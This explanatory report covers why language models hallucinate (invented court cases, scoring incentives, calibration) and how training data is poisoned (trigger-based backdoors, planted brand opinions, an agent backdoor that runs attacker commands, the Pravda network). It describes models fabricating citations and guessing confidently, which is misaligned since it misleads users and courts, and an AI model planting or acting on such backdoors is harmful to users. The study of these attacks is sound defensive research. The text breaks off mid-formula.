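A chatbot that lacks the answer to a question often produces one anyway, in the same fluent style as a correct answer, whereas a robotaxi can stop and request help when its software is uncertain. Researchers call the chatbot's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Many appear in court filings, where lawyers and people representing themselves have cited cases that a chatbot invented.

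### Invented cases in court

In a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, Roberto Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up, according to the Southern District of New York's sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the lawyers at first stood by the cases, and began to admit the truth only after the judge ordered one of them to explain why he should not be punished. In June 2023, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

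Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an accusation alone is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

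The true number is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives three reasons: people miss some of the inventions, judges don't mention all the ones people catch, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers still use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin does not think there are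 "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings rely on AI, so the database cannot show how often AI invents a case.

### Why imitating true text produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of hallucinations. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, and the second concerns the tests that developers use afterwards.

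They first assume that every statement in the training data is true. They then compare producing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a sorter by accepting statements with a probability above some cutoff and rejecting the rest. If the sorter does badly on some kind of statement, the model must also produce false statements of that kind.

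Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones, and set the cutoff at 1/|E|. Test the sorter on a mixture that is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half false statements picked at random. If s is the share that it sorts wrongly, the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

2s − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in real text.

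The proof deals with the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. The sorter can also reject valid statements. Suppose these make up a share b of real text, and therefore b/2 of the test. The total probability the model gives to statements at or below the cutoff of 1/|E| must then be within δ of b. Valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of probability in total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements.

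For example, suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 people, but a model's training data covers only 800 of them. For the other 200, the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, or 364,000 false statements in total, so the cutoff is 1/364,000. Each date for an unfamiliar person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cutoff, so the sorter rejects all 200 true birthdays, which make up 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

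Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cutoff by the same factor. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it doesn't imitate real text. The result therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

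### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will lack. If one mention of a birthday is removed at random from the training data, the chance that that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data equals the share of birthday mentions that are one-offs. The chance is almost the same for a new mention from outside the data. So if 20% of the mentions are one-offs, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and it should get at least about 20% wrong.

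For dates, the exact bound is the one-off share minus 2/364, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, a one-off share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

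This account explains invented references less well, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. Most publications are listed in several places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

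They blame a similar mismatch for mistakes in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, probably because it processes the word as a few tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Charlotin gives a simpler reason for invented court cases in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026): legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill it in with a case that doesn't exist.

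### What a wrong answer should cost

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, the coding test with the faulty answer keys. The tenth gave partial credit.

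They propose to subtract points for errors. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and an error costs L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of one point, 0.75 requires three, and 0.9 requires nine. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as two.) A model that is 70% sure gains an average of 0.4 points by answering if the penalty is one point, but loses an average of 0.2 if the penalty is three, so in the second case it should abstain.

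OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show what each model would have scored per 100 questions with a penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
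| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point, deducting only a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a deduction of one point per error, a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both models, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

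### What happens when models know the penalty

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores.

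| Model | Correct, wrong, abstained: one answer | Correct, wrong, abstained: after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

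When the researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they told the models never to abstain and changed the check to pick the better of the two answers.

Stating the rule helped somewhat even without the check. At a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.43 to 0.46. But at penalties of three and nine, all four models scored below zero. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though under the stated rule an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Either the models could not tell which of their answers were doubtful, or their training had not taught them to withhold those answers.

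Newer models know more, but they still seldom abstain. Artificial Analysis (2025) runs the AA-Omniscience test, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The table combines results the company published in 2026 with two earlier ones from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

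| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the September 2026 results, but it gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra ahead of it overall, 44 to 43. Astra's accuracy was no higher than 65%, so it must have given wrong answers to at most about 21% of the questions. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but ranked third overall, behind two models that made fewer errors. Artificial Analysis has revised the test, so comparisons between dates are rough.

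A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, because a program that never answered anything would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

### Objections to the explanation

*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting any set of statements count as errors, but it assumes that the training text contains none of them. Real training text contains false claims, including some that people planted on purpose. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher in that case, so the assumption does not weaken their conclusion much.

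Models also guess for reasons other than benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during fine-tuning often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models used as graders can mark a fluent falsehood as correct. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove either incentive.

The *Nature* experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a method that reduces errors, but not that developers would build different models as a result. OpenAI has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on shared benchmarks, although each company decides what to reward in training. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy, so the scoreboards do not force developers to choose the model that guesses more.

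Changing the training reward seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models rewarded for answering "I don't know" when uncertain. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model that abstains correctly when the question says an error loses three points may still guess when a lawyer just asks for a supporting case. The right penalty also depends on the use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

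### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A user could choose their own threshold if the model gave a reliable probability with each answer. Stated confidence, like the hospital risk score, is calibrated if it matches the outcomes, which means that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The table shows an imaginary model that answers 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
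|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is 10.5 percentage points. A user who relied only on the 500 answers given with 95% confidence would expect 25 errors but get 100. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost nine, those answers would lose 500 points in total, whereas calibrated ones would gain 250.

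Calibration is different from accuracy. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 73%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it got 730 of the 1,000 right. But the user could not tell the doubtful answers from the safe ones.

Pretraining encourages calibration. Suppose one continuation of a text is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it a probability q. The average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. An overconfident q of 0.95 raises the loss to 0.93.

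Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers has the opposite effect. Suppose one answer is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, although it is wrong 30% of the time. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

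Those measurements use the probabilities inside the model. When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", it generates that number as text, and the number may not match the internal probability. The *Nature* tests of late-2025 models instead measured whether a model answers only when it is likely enough to be right. All four models were overconfident by that standard at the two highest penalties.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

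Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. It can guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%, even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s.

The developer needs n questions with known answers that were not used in training. Each question's score is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the score c at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. For a new question, the method returns every answer with a probability of at least 1 − c.

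With 99 questions and an acceptable miss rate of 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 0.92, the set includes every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 8%. When the model assigns four possible answers probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first three. When it assigns one answer 97%, the set contains only that answer.

The right answer to the new question also has a score. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than c, so the right answer is in the set.

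The guarantee therefore depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If a developer sets c with textbook questions and lawyers then ask about obscure disputes, the set may contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time. The 90% is also an average over all questions. If 80% of questions are easy and the set contains the right answer for 99% of those, the rate for the hard ones could be as low as 54%.

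A weak model can meet the guarantee only by returning large sets, which reflect its uncertainty but are not very helpful. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because it needs a list of candidate answers and a question in ordinary language has a practically unlimited number. A developer can have the model write 20 answers and choose among those, but if all 20 cite invented cases, no value of c will put an answer that cites a real case in the set.

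### What looking up sources fixes

Many chatbots now search the web or a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. Searching helps most with rare facts, since it can find a birthday that appears only once. OpenAI reports that some models get close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA.

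But some questions have no answer in any document, and a search can miss an answer that exists. A model that has learned to guess may still guess in these cases. Searching also does not help with tasks such as counting the letters in a word.

A model can also misreport a source it has found. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court documents. In 53% of them, the cited case did not exist, which anyone can discover by searching a database of court records. Another 20% were false quotations, which a program can find by comparing them with the text of the opinion. A further 26% misdescribed what the court had decided in a real case, and finding these usually requires someone to read the opinion. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, which builds free tools for such checks, adds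 that AI can produce arguments that quietly harm the client.

Asking the model to correct its own work is a poor substitute for checking the source. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft Claude wrote. The lawyer told Claude to fix them and filed the new version without reading it. In May 2026, the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in it, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

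## Polluted and poisoned web text in training data

A language model can also give a bad answer because somebody put that answer in its training text. Developers pretrain models on billions of web pages, far more than their staff could read. Anyone can publish a web page, so attackers can try to poison the training data.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers could poison training data in practice. Some public datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so someone who buys an expired address controls what later users of the dataset download from it. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

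In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

### The same 250 documents at every size

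Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, got either half or twice that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

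To see whether this had happened, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the next token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 20 tokens. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

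The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for a model with 600 million weights, but 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The difference hardly mattered, probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to contradict the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught Pythia, a half-trained public model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined success. When they put many poisoned examples in a single training step, the model needed more in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because it must adjust its weights a certain number of times. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

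Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples it took to create the backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. An attacker could use it to sabotage answers, but not to steal anything. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion weights.

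### From a comment box to a training set

Poisoned text has no effect if the developer's software removes it before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they put their own comments in place of the existing ones in stored copies of pages, then processed the copies with the software used to build Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma.

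The software kept 71.9% of the comments when it extracted text from the pages. Next came three filters. Of the pages that reached each one, 28.8% passed a set of rules on such things as length and repetition, 40.4% passed a check for English and 47.1% passed a quality score. Together, the filters let through 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

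or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times. But some of that 3.4% are on sites that require an account. In a larger sample, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use, and an attacker who used only those would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Many sites also block or delete spam, which a test on stored copies cannot measure. Advertising would not work, because the advertisers' text loads separately and does not reach the dataset.

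The estimate of 190,000 attempts also assumes that 250 comments would have the same effect as Souly's 250 documents. Those documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, while Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments this short can create a backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to remove by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some developers do. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

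### Planted opinions before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues therefore used brand claims to test the effect on models. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped brand names. Models trained on clean text favoured the promoted brand 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this share, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples.

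| Weights | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the higher dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of brands, so a shift of two or three points could be noise.

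The doses were shares of the training text, so larger models, which were trained on more text, got more poison at the same dose. Comparing amounts instead of shares gives some support to Souly's claim. At a dose of 0.1%, the model with 65 million weights was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and its preferences shifted by 18.6 points. At a dose of 0.01%, the model with 709 million weights was trained on about 2.8 million, along with 11 times as much clean text as the smaller model, and its preferences shifted by 17.6 points. With a tenth as much poison, the shifts were 9.5 points for the smaller model and 11.1 for the larger.

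This agreement holds only before fine-tuning, where Souly's pretraining experiments stopped. The papers also tested different behaviours, as Souly's backdoors appear only after a trigger, whereas Graf measured an opinion that the model applies to ordinary questions. Even the lowest dose gave Graf's largest model about 520,000 poisoned tokens, equivalent to some 10,000 comments, and only about two points of the shift remained after fine-tuning. The figure of 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of how much text it takes to change a chatbot's opinions.

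### Harder backdoors need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They took models with up to 4 billion weights, pretrained them on poisoned text, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor could survive this clean training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest.

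With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the success rate ranged from 0.6% to 20.8% and was highest for the middle-sized model. These results show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. But each of these low-dose results comes from a single run, so they cannot establish how the number of documents needed changes with model size.

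Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu's tests and less of the planted opinion in Graf's. This may be because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations corrects how a model answers ordinary questions but includes no examples with the trigger.

However, later training on clean data can sometimes deactivate a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors planted during the first stage of fine-tuning. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to give the attack a success rate above 90%, but a later round of training on clean human preferences deactivated the backdoors.

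These are all laboratory results. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no public report of a hidden implant that stayed dormant in AI agents and then caused widespread destruction on a signal. However, researchers had demonstrated the separate steps.

### Whether theory contradicts the constant number

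A theory from September 2026 links damage to the share of poisoned text, which might seem to contradict Souly's result. But Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study a different kind of damage, the loss of overall quality on clean text. In their training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

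If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents, ε falls as the dataset grows. With 20 times as much text and the same C, Δ would fall to a twentieth if a is 1, or to about a fifth if a is 0.5. A trigger could still work just as well, because ordinary text does not contain it. The theory therefore neither confirms nor refutes that the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant.

It does explain when clean data dilutes poison. A simple argument gives an exponent of 2, because a small share of poison, ε, moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the lowest point of a smooth loss curve, the loss rises with the square of that distance. The exponents in the training runs were not whole numbers, so Halder and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could produce fractional ones. They solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful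 information.

The learner in this model limits the influence of any one example to τ. A low limit discards useful information, but a high one gives poison more influence. If there are only a few clean examples of each feature, they cannot outweigh a poisoned one. A share of features proportional to ε then has an error of about τ, which adds ετ² to the squared error. The lost information adds τ^(−q), where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. Leaving out constants, the total is

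τ^(−q) + ετ².

With the limit that minimises this, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the poison shifts each estimate by only about ετ, and the exponent becomes 2 − 2/q. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme version of the first case because no clean examples contain it. This is consistent with Souly's result, but Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors.

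### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt at poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators concluded that it apparently aimed mainly to influence language models rather than human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

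NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in more than 33% of cases, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. In a separate study, the American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation, warned that the network's articles were likely to flood training data.

But a chatbot can also pick up a false claim from a web search while answering, and seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific Pravda articles. Some researchers therefore blame data voids, which are gaps in search results. If the Pravda network invents a story about an obscure official, reliable outlets have little reason to mention it, so a search for the story returns mostly Pravda pages. The chatbot then summarises those pages, even if its training data contained nothing from the network.

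Later evidence also suggests that Russian propaganda reaches chatbots mainly through search. According to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, Claude supplied almost 10% of referrals to the News Pravda site in the last quarter of 2025, so people were following links in its answers. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Kateryna Syedova, a former US State Department employee, described the approach as an attempt to reach chatbots indirectly by manipulating search engines.

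Data voids would also explain why results vary with the questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that in a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named Pravda as a source in only two of 30 queries. With so few queries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. NDR's result also can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33%, which counts repeated claims whether or not the chatbot named a source.

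The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model cited the foundation's own article for a false story about Ukrainian officials. Demos warns of people planting false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find.

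### How to tell training from search

A tester can ask the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, or it may just be agreeing with the question. To check, the tester can also ask about similar false claims that nobody has published. If a model accepts 10% of those and 12% of Pravda's, training on Pravda explains only about two percentage points of the 12%.

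Dates can also help show where a model got a claim. If the claim first appeared in March and the model's training data ended in January, the model must have found it through search or in the question. A citation is useful evidence only if the cited page exists, because models can invent references.

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which is to train one model with the network's articles and one without, but Graf's figures allow a rough guess. If all 3.6 million articles from 2024 averaged 500 tokens and entered a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.012% of it. In Graf's largest model, a 0.01% share of poisoned data shifted brand preferences by 18.7 points before fine-tuning and 3.3 afterwards. The articles could therefore affect models through training, but filters would remove many of them, and commercial models differ greatly from Graf's.

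Centrum.cz, like other outlets covering Pravda, cites Souly's result as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. Souly and colleagues did not test whether models learned to repeat false claims.

### Filtering by source

The remedy depends on how a chatbot picked up the propaganda. If it found the propaganda through search, its operator can block the sites immediately, but the developer may have to retrain a model that learned it in training.

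TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other outlets under EU sanctions from their training data, and applied extra filters to Russian-language text. But block lists only catch known addresses. NDR found that 80% of the German Pravda site's sources were Telegram channels, and its journalists say the network also exploits Wikipedia, so the same claims can enter the training data from other sources.

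Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could counter planted comments by removing comments before extracting text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing older and newer copies of a page to see what outsiders have added. They add that website owners could require accounts or limit how often people post. Languages with little text online need particular care, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text.

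An imperfect filter can still help. If a backdoor needs 250 documents and the filter catches 99% of the poison, the attacker must get 25,000 poisoned documents into the unfiltered data. False alarms also do less harm than in a hospital, since a developer who wrongly discards 1% of a billion good pages still has 990 million. Recognising the poison is harder, because a fluent false claim looks much like any other sentence. Records of each document's origin help when a source turns out to be bad, particularly because some backdoors can escape every efficient test of the finished model.

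### Models trained on model-written text

Training text can also get worse without an attacker, because language models now write much of what appears online. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that when developers train models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, rare events disappear from what the models produce and their behaviour narrows. Researchers call this model collapse.

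Chance alone can make rare things disappear. Suppose a word occurs in one sentence in 1,000. A model learns this correctly and writes 1,000 sentences for the next model to learn from. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model that learns only from those sentences will never use the word, and neither will any model that learns only from its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error that build up over generations: models too simple to represent the data, and training that fails to find the best weights.

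Keeping the original data helps because errors otherwise build up from one model to the next. Suppose each model estimates an average from n examples with variance σ². The first model's estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If the second model learns only from n examples that the first one generates, its estimate contains the first model's error plus a new error with the same variance. After t generations, the error variance is tσ²/n, which grows without limit as t increases.

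Now suppose each developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones. The new batch at generation t is only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for 1/t as much, and the variance becomes

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

However many generations follow, this never exceeds about 1.64σ²/n. The table compares the results for the tenth model.

| Training data for the tenth model | Error variance, as a multiple of σ²/n |
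|---|---|
| Only the ninth model's output | 10 |
| The original data and all later output | 1.55 |
| Ten times as much original data | 0.1 |

Research on real generative models is consistent with the first two rows. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work showing that collapse stops when developers accumulate real data alongside model-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that collapse is inevitable without real data, but a high enough share of real data keeps models stable.

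*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a bell curve. If each generation completely replaces the data, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is on average at least

1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn)),

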